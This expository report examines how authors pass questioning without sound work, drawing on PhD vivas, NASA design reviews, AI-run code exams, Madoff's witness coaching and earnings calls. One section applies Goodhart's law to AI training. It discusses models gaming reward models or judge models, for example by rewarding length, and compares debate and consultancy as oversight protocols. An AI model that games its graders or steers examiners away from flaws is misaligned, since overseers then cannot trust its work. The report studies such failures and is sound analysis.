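# Rehearsed and performative defenses: how authors pass questioning without sound work, and which protocols resist it

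## What is a defense supposed to show, and how can it be passed without sound work?

A defense is a session in which the author of a piece of work answers questions about it, and an examiner judges the work partly by the answers. Doctoral students defend a thesis, engineers defend a design before anyone builds it, and financial firms answer questions from the officials who supervise them. Either party may be an AI system. The examiner usually wants to know whether the work is sound, meaning correct or fit for its purpose, whatever its author says about it. Good answers are only indirect evidence of soundness, and how strong that evidence is depends on the questioning protocol: who asks, what the examiner sees, and how the examiner chooses questions and scores answers.

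### What happens in a defense

British universities call the thesis defense a viva voce, or viva. At the University of Sheffield, the examiners read the thesis, write separate preliminary reports, compare them shortly before the session, question the candidate, and then announce their recommendation. Sheffield's *The oral examination (viva voce)* lists four purposes: the examiners should satisfy themselves that the work is the candidate's own, hear the candidate defend it, test the candidate's grasp of the field, and confirm that this knowledge meets the standard for the degree. The list does not include checking whether the findings are right. A University of York handbook page, *thesis examination*, includes the quality of the work and the choice of methods, listed separately from authorship and knowledge of the subject.

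Examiners mostly judge a thesis's quality by reading it. Houston (2018), in *A study of the PhD examination*, observed ten vivas in Britain and interviewed 43 people involved in such examinations. Most of those who discussed the point thought a viva was more likely to change the corrections a candidate must make than to turn a pass into a fail. The viva mattered more when the thesis was borderline. One examiner described a "relatively poor thesis" whose author did well in the viva, which confirmed the examiners' view that the candidate should pass. Houston warns that her sample was unlikely to include difficult vivas.

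The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs robotic missions for NASA, holds a critical design review before it starts to build a subsystem. JPL's *Critical Design Review for Unmanned Missions* (1995) describes the procedure. A manager one level above the project appoints a board of knowledgeable people with no direct part in the work. The project team presents its design, its analyses and the results of tests on engineering models. The board writes up its findings, the project manager answers each in writing, and the higher manager approves the answers. Standing boards also review NASA's larger programs at set points in a project's life. Under NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), these boards can advise a project but not give it orders.

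A regulatory interview has a less fixed format. Officials ask a firm's staff how the business works and compare the answers with records, but the firm often supplies both the interviewees and the records. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission questioned Bernard Madoff this way years before his investment business collapsed as a fraud.

All these examiners have more material than they can check. A reviewer who reads 500 lines of code an hour would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to read a million lines. A dissertation may rest on years of laboratory work that no examiner saw, and a long plan may rest on forecasts from many departments. JPL's agenda for a single review has 31 items, from mass and power to spare parts, and the last is the results of more detailed reviews that other people have already done. A question takes a minute and can address any part of the work,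 so examiners who cannot inspect all of the work sample the author's knowledge of it.

### From good answers to sound work

The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. Good answers suggest that the author understands the work.
2. Understanding suggests that the author did the work, or at least checked it.
3. Work that a competent person did or checked is probably sound.

Each step is uncertain. If each had a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones held, all three would hold about 73% of the time.

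Suppose an engineer defends the design of a footbridge that will serve a new stadium. The calculations assume a crowd load of 3 kilonewtons per square meter, but the bridge needs to carry 5. The bridge is too weak even though the arithmetic is correct.

The step from answers to understanding fails if the engineer has memorized a colleague's explanation of the load figure and delivers it well, but could not say what would happen to the girders if the figure changed. The step from understanding to checking fails if she is an expert on footbridges who took the calculations from a junior and never opened them. She can explain crowd loading better than anyone in the room, but she has not caught the wrong number on page 40. The last step fails if she understands the design and did every calculation herself, checking it twice, but the design is wrong because she worked from a site brief that predates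 the plans for the stadium.

Authorship is about who produced the work, understanding is about what someone can now explain and criticize, and soundness is a property of the work itself. Any of the three can be present without the others. A defense gives its most direct evidence about understanding.

Even that evidence is noisy. In *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests*, Mikhelson (2026) argues that face-to-face oral exams often measure public speaking and the handling of stress rather than knowledge of the subject. Mikhelson has built a typed, AI-run alternative and so has an interest in the comparison, but the point is old in assessment research. Nerves can make an author who understands the work do badly, and a smooth speaker can do well without understanding it. This report calls a defense performative when it persuades through delivery, such as fluency and confidence, rather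 than through what the answers show about the work.

Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), in *greCAPTCHA*, tested how well answers separate authors from other people. They gave 31 researchers a written exam on one of their own papers and another on a paper they had received the day before. Each exam had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. An AI system wrote the questions, and another automated step graded the answers. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on the researchers' own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. When one exam of each kind was picked at random, the own-paper exam had the higher score about 90 percent of the time.

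That is a strong result for fifteen minutes of questions, though there were exceptions in both directions. One participant, who recognized the unfamiliar paper as close to their own research area, scored 50.6 on it after five minutes of preparation, against 53.1 on their own. Three junior researchers did worse on their own papers than on a stranger's. The exam is meant to measure the "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to assess the work critically. Payan and colleagues point out that an author with this capacity may never have used it, that the work may still be incorrect, and that a knowledgeable author can fabricate evidence. They compared scores by authorship and did not grade the papers for correctness, so the 90 percent figure does not measure whether the work was correct.

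### Three authors of unsound work

Authors of unsound work differ in what they know, and questioning affects them differently.

An honest author who is wrong usually helps the examiner find the mistake. The engineer with the outdated brief names it when asked where the load figure came from, and an examiner who knows about the stadium can see the mistake at once. If nobody in the room knows about the stadium, she passes without deceiving anyone.

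An author who does not understand the work is easier to expose. One of Houston's interviewees recalled examiners who suspected that someone else had done a candidate's statistics. When they pressed the point in the viva, the candidate admitted to not having done the analysis or understood the results. The admission settled the questions of authorship and understanding, but not whether the statistics were right, since whoever did them may have been competent.

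The hardest case is the author who knows of the flaw and hides it. Suppose the engineer has noticed the stadium, worked out that the girders need to be heavier, and kept quiet because the budget won't cover them. She has done and checked the work, and probably understands it better than the honest engineer does. She may well get the top mark in an exam that scores understanding. She also knows which questions could expose the flaw, and can practice steering the discussion toward topics she can handle. Because evidence of competence won't reveal what she is hiding, an examiner needs to give her a reason to disclose it or check the load figure without relying on her.

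### Preparing to understand and preparing to answer

Universities rightly tell candidates to prepare. In *oral examinations*, De Montfort University advises students to reread the thesis, assess its strengths and weaknesses for themselves, and try to anticipate the issues examiners will raise. Sheffield's guidance lists mock vivas and practice answering key questions.

Some preparation adds understanding. A candidate who rereads the thesis looking for weaknesses may find a real one, and can then fix it or admit it. What the candidate learns also helps with questions nobody predicted. Other preparation produces only stock answers, which an author prepares for expected questions and which may not help with any others. The engineer who has memorized a paragraph about 3 kilonewtons has a stock answer. If she had recalculated the girders at several loads, she would have been ready for the same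 question and might have begun to wonder about the figure.

A supervisor can use a mock viva to keep asking why the candidate chose a method until the candidate runs out of reasons, or to supply a good sentence to say. Candidates prepared in these two ways may look alike in the real defense, at least as long as the examiner sticks to the expected questions. Reading a paper with a purpose also differs from having it explained. One participant in the study by Payan and colleagues had an AI system explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3 out of 100 on it.

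### Goodhart's law

When a degree or a contract depends on answers, authors have a reason to work on the answers. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes a more popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In this report, Goodharting means raising a measured score in ways that break its link to the quality it was meant to measure.

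Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which the link can break. In a defense they look like this:

- Regressional: a score mixes quality with luck, so the candidate with the best score of the year probably also had a lucky set of questions.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Fluent answers usually go with knowledge, but a candidate with a flawless reply to everything may have seen the questions.
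- Causal: someone acts on the score, or on something that feeds it, without touching the quality. A department coaches its students in presentation because good theses used to go with clear answers, and the answers improve while the theses stay as they were.
- Adversarial: an author with other aims exploits the measure. The engineer learns that the board scores command of detail, and buries the load figure under detail.

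The regressional case has simple mathematics. Let G be the soundness of the work and M the examiner's score, with M = G + X, where X is noise that averages zero. If G and X are independent and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, then among authors with score m the average soundness is

μ + (m − μ) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)),

where μ is the overall average and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When soundness and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, and an author who scores 20 points above average has work that is on average only 10 points better. High scorers are still the right ones to pick. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, because an examiner who knows how noisy the score is can mark it down accordingly. Extremal failures are harder to foresee, since nothing in the ordinary range gives warning of them.

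*On Goodhart's law* analyzes the same equation and finds only a weak effect when the noise is normally distributed. But when extreme values are much more common in the noise than in the goal (the noise has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. If a few authors were that much more persuasive than everyone else, an examiner choosing among the very highest scorers would do worse by taking the highest.

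Manheim and Garrabrant also divide the adversarial cases into two kinds. Some authors set out to deceive for their own reasons. Others form that aim only after the examiner attaches a prize to the score. This second kind is the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### Defenses for AI authors

These distinctions matter for AI authors because developers can apply pressure in two ways. Selection keeps the authors that pass a test and discards the rest without changing any of them, which is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures. Training adjusts a model to make behavior that scored well more likely. Because this changes the author, it can also produce causal and adversarial failures.

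The reward is the score that training assigns to a piece of behavior, and it need not correspond to anything the developer values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example. If longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long, a system that has learned to predict people's ratings may give credit for length itself. Optimizing for its scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

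Often the reward comes from a judge model, an AI model that scores the answers or work of another model or of a person. Payan and colleagues used one to compare typed replies with a list of expected points, and 16 of the 31 participants disagreed with some of its marking, several because it stuck so closely to the list. Training a model against such a grader would reward it for matching the list, which overlaps with understanding the paper but is narrower.

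Researchers also study two simplified forms of defense in which the judge knows less than the experts. In consultancy, one expert, who may be arguing for a wrong answer, tries to convince the judge. The judge can ask questions, but only that expert answers them. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers. In the footbridge example, a consultant assigned to defend the 3-kilonewton figure could talk at length about safety margins without mentioning the stadium. An opposing debater would only have to mention it, and the judge would then have to decide whether it mattered.

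## How closely do answers under questioning track the quality of the work?

Testing whether good answers go with sound work requires scoring each separately and comparing the scores. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) did this in *Explain Your Code*, a study of an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. An AI system questioned 247 students about programs they had submitted and had been allowed to write with AI assistants. The quality of the students' answers had no detectable relation to the quality of their programs.

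### The Bar-Ilan exam

The course set three programming exercises, and students took 546 exams in all. Each exam gave students 16 minutes to read three questions on a screen and type their answers. The Bar-Ilan system asked about specific lines of the student's own code, whereas an AI voice exam at New York University worked from a description of each student's project.

The system consists of three agents. They run on the same language model but have different instructions and different information:

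| Agent | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | The student's code, a menu of topics, and the answers as they arrive | Three questions, and a score from 1 to 5 for each answer |
| Code reviewer | The assignment and the code, but not the exam | A code quality score |
| Grader | The assignment and the exam transcript, including the examiner's scores, but not the code | An oral score |

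In one exam, a student's program contained an empty signal handler, and the examiner asked why the program did not print its output there. The student gave sensible practical reasons but missed the main one, that the usual printing command is unsafe inside a signal handler. The answer earned 3 out of 5, on a scale where explaining both what the code does and why earns a 5.

Sarne and colleagues kept the grader and the code reviewer apart so that clean code could not raise the oral score and a fluent defense could not raise the code score. The separation was incomplete because the grader saw any lines the examiner had quoted and started from scores set by the examiner, which had read the code. This exposure to the code would most likely make the two scores agree more, so it is unlikely to explain a lack of agreement. The grader also received the code reviewer's assessment of how machine-generated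 the code looked. That assessment could have pushed the scores apart, but the result did not change when Sarne and colleagues held it constant.

### Two scores that rank students differently

Sarne and colleagues compared the scores using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same people. It is +1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

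The correlation between oral score and code quality was −0.073 across 216 students on the third exercise, the only one for which the whole class was due to take the AI exam. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −0.205 to +0.063. The correlations for the first two exercises were similar, at −0.014 and −0.106.

The oral score tracked how students were doing in the rest of their degree. On the third exercise, its correlation with their grade average was +0.419. If both scores are normally distributed, this means that in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs, the student with the better grades also has the better oral score, compared with 50% by chance. Code quality had no clear relation to grade average on any exercise.

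Sarne and colleagues considered the near-zero correlation between oral score and code quality a success. They wanted the oral score to do more than repeat the code review, so before extracting the exam data they required the correlation to be clearly below 0.30. They suggest, but did not test, that when students can use AI, their code reveals little about them and their explanations reveal more.

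These oral scores were almost useless for telling which programs were better, so an examiner who wants to judge the work needs something else from a defense.

### Range restriction

The class submitted few bad programs, so these results do not show that bad programs pass easily. Suppose a board reviews a hundred footbridges, and every one can carry between 4.9 and 5.1 kilonewtons per square meter. Questioning the engineers will not sort these bridges by strength, though the same questions might have exposed the designer of a 3-kilonewton bridge. A correlation shrinks when the things being compared hardly differ, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

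The course ran automated tests on the programs for the first two exercises. About 99% of the students who took the oral exam scored at least 90 out of 100 on these tests, so the tests could barely rank them. The code quality scores varied more, but still less than the oral scores. Across the three exercises, their standard deviations were 5 to 8 points, compared with 9 to 13 for the oral scores. The third exercise had no automated tests, so its result depends entirely on the code reviewer.

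A standard formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let r be the correlation in a varied group, and let u be the spread of quality in the narrower group divided by its spread in the varied one. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

With r = 0.5 and u = 1/3, this comes to 0.19. A fairly strong relationship among varied programs would look weak in a class where nearly everyone's program worked.

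The code quality scores also contained a large error. The teaching staff had supplied a faulty file with the third exercise, and in 148 of 216 reviews the code reviewer took points off the student for it. With those points restored, the correlation was +0.002, and the upper end of the interval was +0.135. If programs in a more varied class differed three times as much, the formula would raise that upper end to about 0.38. The corrected data are therefore compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one that the narrow range hid. The 0.38 figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much more the programs in another class would vary. For the same reason, Sarne and colleagues did not correct their automated test results for the narrow range.

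On the first exercise, however, the code reviewer's scores correlated with the automated test results at +0.573, so the reviewer was not scoring at random. The oral score tracked neither the reviewer's scores nor the test results.

The marking scheme explains part of the gap. The examiner could ask about a flaw it noticed, but the score depended on how well the student explained the code, and a clear account of faulty code can earn high marks. The scheme was also lenient. One student could not explain a command that ends a loop in their own script, and wrongly insisted that the loop kept running, but still received an oral score of 69 out of 100. The system did report to staff that it had not established authorship.

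The Bar-Ilan results are good evidence that the oral score and the code score measure different things. Measuring how often bad work passes questioning would require a similar exam on programs with known, serious faults.

### Longer answers and second attempts

Students who typed more words got higher oral scores, with correlations of +0.437, +0.385 and +0.373 on the three exercises, but their code was no better. Longer explanations are often better, but the grader may also have rewarded length itself, and Sarne and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they controlled for length on the third exercise, the correlation between oral score and grade average fell from +0.415 to +0.349, so length accounted for some of that relationship but not most of it. On the first exercise, the correlation after controlling for length was +0.222, with an interval that just included zero.

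Retakes raise a similar problem. Students could ask to retake an exam, staff always agreed, and the last score counted. In the 58 cases where a student retook an exam, the median change in oral score was a gain of 11 points. Forty-five scores rose, twelve fell and one stayed the same. These gains may not come from practice, because students mostly asked for a retake when they were unhappy with their score. A low score usually includes some bad luck, so the next attempt tends to be better even if the student has learned nothing. This is regression to the mean, which also makes the highest scorers look better than they are.

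A rough calculation shows that luck could produce a gain of about this size. Students' oral scores on two different exercises had a correlation of only 0.313. If scores on two attempts at the same exercise were no more strongly correlated, and were equally spread, a student who scored 15 points below average would on average score about 5 below the next time, a gain of 10 points without any learning. The calculation probably overstates the effect, because students may understand one of their programs better than another. Still, the 11-point gain is not a reliable measure of the effect of practice.

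The marking was consistent. Sarne and colleagues ran the grader five more times on each of 50 transcripts, and in 44 cases all five scores fell within 5 points of each other. Most of the difference between a student's two exams must therefore come from the questions, the student's answers on the day, and how well the student understood each program. Scores from human examiners also seem to vary between a student's exams. In another course, staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams, and the two scores correlated at 0.34.

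No human examiner independently scored the Bar-Ilan exams for comparison. Five students appealed their oral scores, and the teaching assistants upheld all five appeals.

### Authors and well-informed strangers

The exam that Payan and colleagues built for researchers draws a sharper distinction, but between authors and other readers. Their main statistic, the AUC (area under the curve), was 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. This means that when an exam on the test-taker's own paper was randomly paired with one on someone else's paper, the own-paper exam had the higher score about 90 percent of the time.

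The eight questions came from four families, two from each:

- **Planted error:** choose which of several versions of a claim matches the paper.
- **Unstated rationale:** explain a choice of method that the paper does not explain.
- **Background knowledge:** define a concept that the paper relies on but does not define, and explain why it matters there.
- **Failure mode:** name a realistic condition under which the method or main finding would break down, and explain why.

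The planted-error questions, the only multiple-choice ones, were nearly useless for telling authors from strangers (AUC 0.595). Leaving them out raised the AUC of the whole exam to 0.934. Participants could search the paper for the right answer, and they averaged 71 out of 100 on these questions for unfamiliar papers, compared with 85 for their own papers.

The failure-mode questions produced a much larger gap, with averages of 5.7 on unfamiliar papers and 34.5 on participants' own. The answers were not in the papers, because the instructions for writing these questions ruled out any limitation the paper mentioned. Generic replies, such as that the sample was small, earned no credit.

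This helps explain why the participant who had an AI system explain the unfamiliar paper scored 1.3 on it, against 51 on their own. The unfamiliar paper was about computational linguistics, which is close to that participant's field. An explanation of a paper covers its contents, but most of the exam was about what the paper left out. The participant who nearly matched their own-paper score after five minutes of preparation scored higher on the stranger's paper than on their own in the failure-mode questions, 76 against 45. This participant probably already knew enough to work out where such a study would go wrong.

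Two people are too few to show how much expertise helps. Across all 31 participants, those given a paper from their own field did not score significantly higher than those given one from a distant field. One participant spent 30 minutes on a closely related paper and scored 8.4. They had suspected that the paper had significant flaws, but the exam left them wondering whether they misunderstood their own field. Nobody established whether the flaws were real. If they were, this participant had noticed what a reviewer most needs to know, despite scoring very low.

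Payan and colleagues do not present the exam as a test of correctness, and other automated examiners are built for similarly limited purposes. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes a viva simulator that gives a single score for confidence that the student wrote the essay.

机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes how Shah, who worked on the exam with Payan, also questioned authors as an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. He picked ten submissions that were due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk. He met authors from seven of the ten, and three could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol stood for. The journal rejected all ten papers. In one case Shah found a major error in a main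 result while reading the paper, and the author then admitted it.

The trial confirms that some people submit papers they cannot explain. It offers little evidence on whether answers track quality, because it again covered a restricted range, this time papers an editor already thought poor. Shah would also have had to question people who wrote good papers and see whether they answered better.

### Sound work that fails questioning

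Students who wrote sound work can also answer questions about it badly. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, studied this in an online programming course for working adults in Finland. Students submitted small programs for automated testing, then answered two or three questions about their own code on a short form. On the first exercise, 27 of the 72 students whose programs passed every test gave at least one wrong or irrelevant answer. On the second, 20 of 66 did. An examiner who rejected every program whose author made such a mistake would have rejected about a third of the working ones.

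Some of those students had probably got a working program by guessing or copying. Others may have understood their program but explained it badly. The course was in English, which was not the first language of many students. One wrote that a printed value can't be accessed, which is wrong as written but close to right if the student meant that the rest of the program can't use the value. The form also gave full points for any answer, so students had little reason to answer carefully.

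A later study avoided the writing problem by using multiple-choice questions that software generated from each student's program. In *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023) gave these questions to 291 engineering students who had written a program to calculate average rainfall. The questions were deliberately easy, such as which words in the program were variable names or what a particular line was for. Even so, 27% of the students got at least one wrong, and nearly all of them had working programs.

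Researchers who know their subject can fail too. Payan and colleagues estimate that their exam's false-positive rate, the share of genuine authors it wrongly flags, could fall to about 20%, and they attribute these errors more to strict marking than to the questions. Three people ran out of time on their own papers and averaged 10.4. Three others were asked about parts of a joint paper that a co-author had handled.

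An error rate of that size matters a lot when most authors are honest. Suppose 1,000 researchers take the exam and 100 of them do not understand their papers. At a 20% error rate, the exam wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who do. Even if it also flags all 100 who don't, most of the people it flags understand their work.

The Finnish studies include a few programs that did not work, a comparison the Bar-Ilan class could hardly provide. In the 2021 study, one question asked where a function's input values came from. Of the 11 students whose programs had failed a test, 8 answered it wrongly, compared with 27% of those whose programs had passed. Answers in that study tracked quality, at least for small programs by beginners. In the 2023 study, all 13 students with faulty programs identified the variables correctly, and 12 of them correctly explained the purpose of the line they were asked about.

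## How do authors prepare answers and steer the questions?

An author who expects questioning can prepare stock answers beforehand and steer the examiner toward safer topics during the session. Both are easier when the author can guess what the examiner will ask. Doctoral candidates can often guess the topics but seldom the exact questions.

### Predictable questions in doctoral examinations

Vernon Trafford and Shosh Leshem, who research doctoral education, analyzed the questions examiners asked in 25 vivas, in subjects from history to biomedicine. Their 2002 list, reprinted in Finn's *Getting a PhD* (2005), has 12 general questions, ten of them with several variants. Examiners ask candidates why they chose the topic, how they arrived at the research design, how far the findings generalize and what the thesis adds to knowledge. They also ask candidates to criticize their own thesis and say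 what they will do after the doctorate.

Trafford and Leshem sorted the questions after the examiners had asked them, so the list shows that questions fall into familiar groups but not that a candidate could have predicted them. In their later guidebook, *Stepping Stones to Achieving your Doctorate* (2008), they write that most questions follow from the examiners' preliminary reports on the thesis, so the details differ between candidates.

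Those details can matter a great deal. One examiner on the list asked how a study had obtained replies from 100 percent of its respondents, who were adolescents in schools and "not known for complying with such requests". The question belongs to the group about why a candidate chose a particular research instrument, but a stock answer about the instrument's merits would not address whether the data are believable. Finn also warns that specific questions, such as those about the assumptions behind a statistical test, are harder to prepare for.

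General themes still take up much of the questioning. In one viva that Trafford and Leshem mapped, 53 percent of the 36 questions were about how the candidate drew the findings together, criticized the research and contributed to knowledge. A candidate could have prepared for many of these.

The guidebook advises candidates to talk through answers to the 12 questions without looking at the thesis. A helper can spend an hour asking the questions and adding follow-ups, which are the only part of the practice that tests much more than delivery. The candidate can record the session to check the clarity, length and vocabulary of the answers.

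A mock viva can be much more thorough. In the fullest version that Trafford and Leshem describe, two experienced examiners read the whole thesis, write separate reports and question the candidate in the room where the real viva will take place, or in an identical one. If they find a weakness before the candidate submits the thesis, the candidate can correct it. After submission, the candidate can no longer change the text and can only decide how to handle the point if it comes up, and so "get your defence in first".

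Trafford and Leshem did not measure how much rehearsal helps. They report a common belief among supervisors and examiners that judgments before and after the viva agree about 90 percent of the time, so rehearsal may have little room to change the outcome of a British viva. It can matter more when officials question a firm without having independently checked its records.

### Madoff coaches a witness

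In December 2005, Bernard Madoff coached executives of Fairfield Greenwich who were about to answer questions about him from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their investment firm had placed billions of dollars with Madoff, who was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing investors with money from new ones. He sent clients statements that showed large gains, but he was not investing their money. Madoff opened the call, which lasted about an hour, by telling the executives that "this conversation never took place". The Massachusetts securities regulator released a recording of the call in 2009, and ABC News published extracts in *The Madoff Tape* (2009).

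Madoff gave Fairfield a stock answer to use. Polizeros' *Fairfield Greenwich and Madoff* (2009), a blog post, quotes it from the Massachusetts court filing. Fairfield was to say that Madoff had been in business for 45 years and was a well-known broker, and that the firm assumed he was acting properly. Madoff's long career was real, so a witness could say this without obviously lying. The answer explained why Fairfield trusted Madoff, but it didn't help the SEC learn how anyone could tell that the trades had taken place.

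In the extracts in CNN's *Madoff*, he also told the executives that the less they knew about how he carried out trades, the better off they were, and warned that SEC staff "try and draw out information". This differs from rehearsing an answer, because a witness who knows nothing about the trading can be truthful and still be useless to the examiner. Ignorance also makes witnesses harder to compare, because an examiner can catch two of them contradicting each other only if both claim to know something.

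Madoff also told the executives to be casual, to play down the ties between the two firms and not to volunteer answers. Near the end of the conversation, a Fairfield executive described the plan as "Answer the question, and move on." Madoff also supplied missing details when they asked. According to WBUR's *Madoff Recorded Coaching Witness To Outsmart SEC* (2009), when one executive asked how many people decided when to buy and sell, Madoff replied that several people discussed it but that he was "the one that pulls the trigger".

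The tape is good evidence of what Madoff advised, but weaker evidence of what Fairfield then told the SEC. Fairfield told CNN that it had ignored Madoff's request to keep the call secret, told the SEC about the call and answered every question accurately. The firm paid $8 million to settle the Massachusetts case, and the state dropped its fraud charges.

SEC staff knew that Fairfield and Madoff's firm were talking. On December 21, 2005, they interviewed a witness by telephone. The next day, Fairfield's general counsel told Simona Suh, the SEC attorney on the case, that he would discuss the interview with Madoff. Suh wrote in a memo, filed with an email exchange between Lamore and Suh (2005), that the staff could ask Fairfield to keep the interview private but could not require it. Madoff could therefore learn what the SEC had asked Fairfield before he testified. The general counsel had also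 warned that the inquiry might have serious consequences for Madoff. Peter Lamore, an SEC examiner, asked Suh why it would have such consequences if there was no problem with what Madoff was doing.

### How Madoff handled the examiners

After Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, investigated why the agency had missed it. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarizes his office's report, OIG-509, for the US Senate. Between 1992 and 2008, the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business. It carried out three examinations and two investigations, and questioned Madoff himself several times.

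Kotz found that examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, asked him about them and accepted implausible explanations at face value. One episode involved options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. The SEC had found emails in which employees of another firm worked out, step by step, that Madoff could not be trading options in the volume he claimed. No exchange handled enough of them, and nobody could identify who was on the other side of the trades. When examiners asked, Madoff said he no longer used options. The law firm Cooley recounts in *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled* that the examiners then dropped the issue, although his reply contradicted the strategy he claimed to follow.

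Documents from Madoff could have the same effect. In sworn testimony to the SEC's inspector general (2009), Suh said her team at first focused on whether he was reporting false returns to clients. The team dropped that question when it learned that he instead sent clients account statements and trade confirmations. But Madoff's firm produced those too, and invented trades are no more reliable than invented returns. The team still planned to check the trades.

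It never happened, although staff came close several times. Kotz describes five attempts to get information from outside the firm:

| Inquiry | Outside check | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC) | Staff got the records from Madoff, not from DTC |
| First of two examinations, 2004–05 | Letter asking an industry regulator for trading data | Staff drafted it but did not send it, saying the data would take too long to review |
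| Second of the two examinations | Request to a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | The institution reported no activity for the period, and nobody followed up |
| Investigation from 2005 | Request to the industry regulator about Madoff's options on one date | The regulator found none, and staff took no further steps |
| Same investigation | Letter to Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Staff drafted it but decided not to send it |

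The simplest check was to ask DTC, an independent clearing agency, for reports of the positions that Madoff's firm held. If he had not bought the shares on his clients' statements, the positions would not match, however well he answered questions. When the SEC questioned him in 2006, he gave the staff his DTC account number and expected them to call on Monday morning. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal. Nobody called. Kotz believed that asking DTC itself would very probably have exposed the fraud as early as 1992.

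Weaknesses in the SEC's inquiries also helped Madoff pass questioning. Suh had never worked on a Ponzi scheme case before, and the examinations of 2004 and 2005 had concentrated on front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders. In the most detailed complaint, the analyst Harry Markopolos had rated front-running unlikely and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Madoff did not need to steer those examiners away from the possibility of a Ponzi scheme, because they were already focused on front-running. The SEC's separate *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations* (2009) also criticizes examiners for leaving contradictions unresolved and for not getting trading data from an independent source.

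Some private firms did better than the SEC with fewer powers. Kotz found several that had looked into Madoff and stayed away, because the returns were implausible for such an ordinary strategy and there was no sign of anyone trading options with him. Other investors were reassured by the SEC's examinations, which had failed to find the fraud and which Madoff mentioned to hesitant clients.

### Scripted answers on earnings calls

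Earnings calls provide evidence from thousands of firms. Every quarter, managers of publicly traded companies present their results by telephone and then take questions from financial analysts. Managers prepare the text of the presentation in advance, and they can also script their answers, which are supposed to be spontaneous.

In *Can Investors Detect Managers' Lack of Spontaneity?* (2016), Joshua Lee, an accounting researcher at Florida State University, estimated how scripted managers' answers were. Lee compared their use of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, in the presentation and in the answers. Speakers choose these words mostly out of habit, and the pattern usually changes when they stop reading and start to improvise. If the answers closely match the presentation in style, the managers probably prepared them. The measure is indirect, and a manager whose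 natural speech resembles prepared remarks would look scripted.

The sample covered 2,861 firms over ten years. IR Magazine reports that share prices rose an average of 0.1 percent in the two days around a call, after adjusting for the market. Among the fifth of firms with the most scripted answers, prices fell 0.2 percent. Lee argues that scripting is a sign of bad news that managers know about and investors do not yet, and that investors notice the lack of spontaneity and mark the shares down.

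The difference is only 0.3 percentage points on average, so it would not help an investor decide whether a particular firm is hiding something. The averages alone also don't show how much of the fall is a reaction to the script, since firms with disappointing results have more reason to script their answers and are also more likely to lose value.

Lee recommends listening for changes within a call. In a press release from the American Accounting Association, which published the study, Lee says that a shift from spontaneous answers to scripted-sounding ones suggests a sensitive issue. This method compares each manager only with themselves, so a naturally stiff speaker does not arouse suspicion just by sounding stiff. In the footbridge review, the engineer might talk freely about the girders and the paint, then recite two polished sentences when someone mentions the crowd load. That shift would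 give the board a reason to check the crowd load figure, though it would not show that the figure was wrong.

### Answering a different question

A stock answer is more useful to an author who can deliver it whatever the examiner asks. Trafford and Leshem give an example from a viva on a medical drug trial, where the examiner first asked the candidate to say something about himself. The candidate described his medical training and his interest in statistics, then explained why the trial was important and under-researched, as he had planned to do before the viva. Trafford and Leshem present the tactic as useful but risky, since many examiners prefer a candidate to answer only what they asked.

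This candidate had an open invitation to talk. Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether speakers can get away with the same thing after a specific question. Participants in four experiments watched or heard a mock political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care. Some participants had heard a question about health care, and others had heard one about illegal drug use, a similar topic. Afterward, participants picked the question they had heard from four options, so blind guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

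Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected when a participant remembered the real question. The table shows how many did. For the first experiment, the two middle columns cover participants who received no special instructions.

| Experiment | Answer matched the question | Answer fitted a similar question | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 333 people, video | 88% | 39% | 69% when told to check whether speakers answered the question |
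| 2: 243 people, audio | 82% | 54% | 70% when the real question was about the War on Terror |
| 3: 275 people, video | 84% | 67% | 84% when the speaker gave a halting answer to the real question |
| 4: 288 people, video | 85% | 39% | 88% when the question about drugs stayed on screen |

The added conditions in the first and fourth experiments both involved the answer about health care to the question about drugs.

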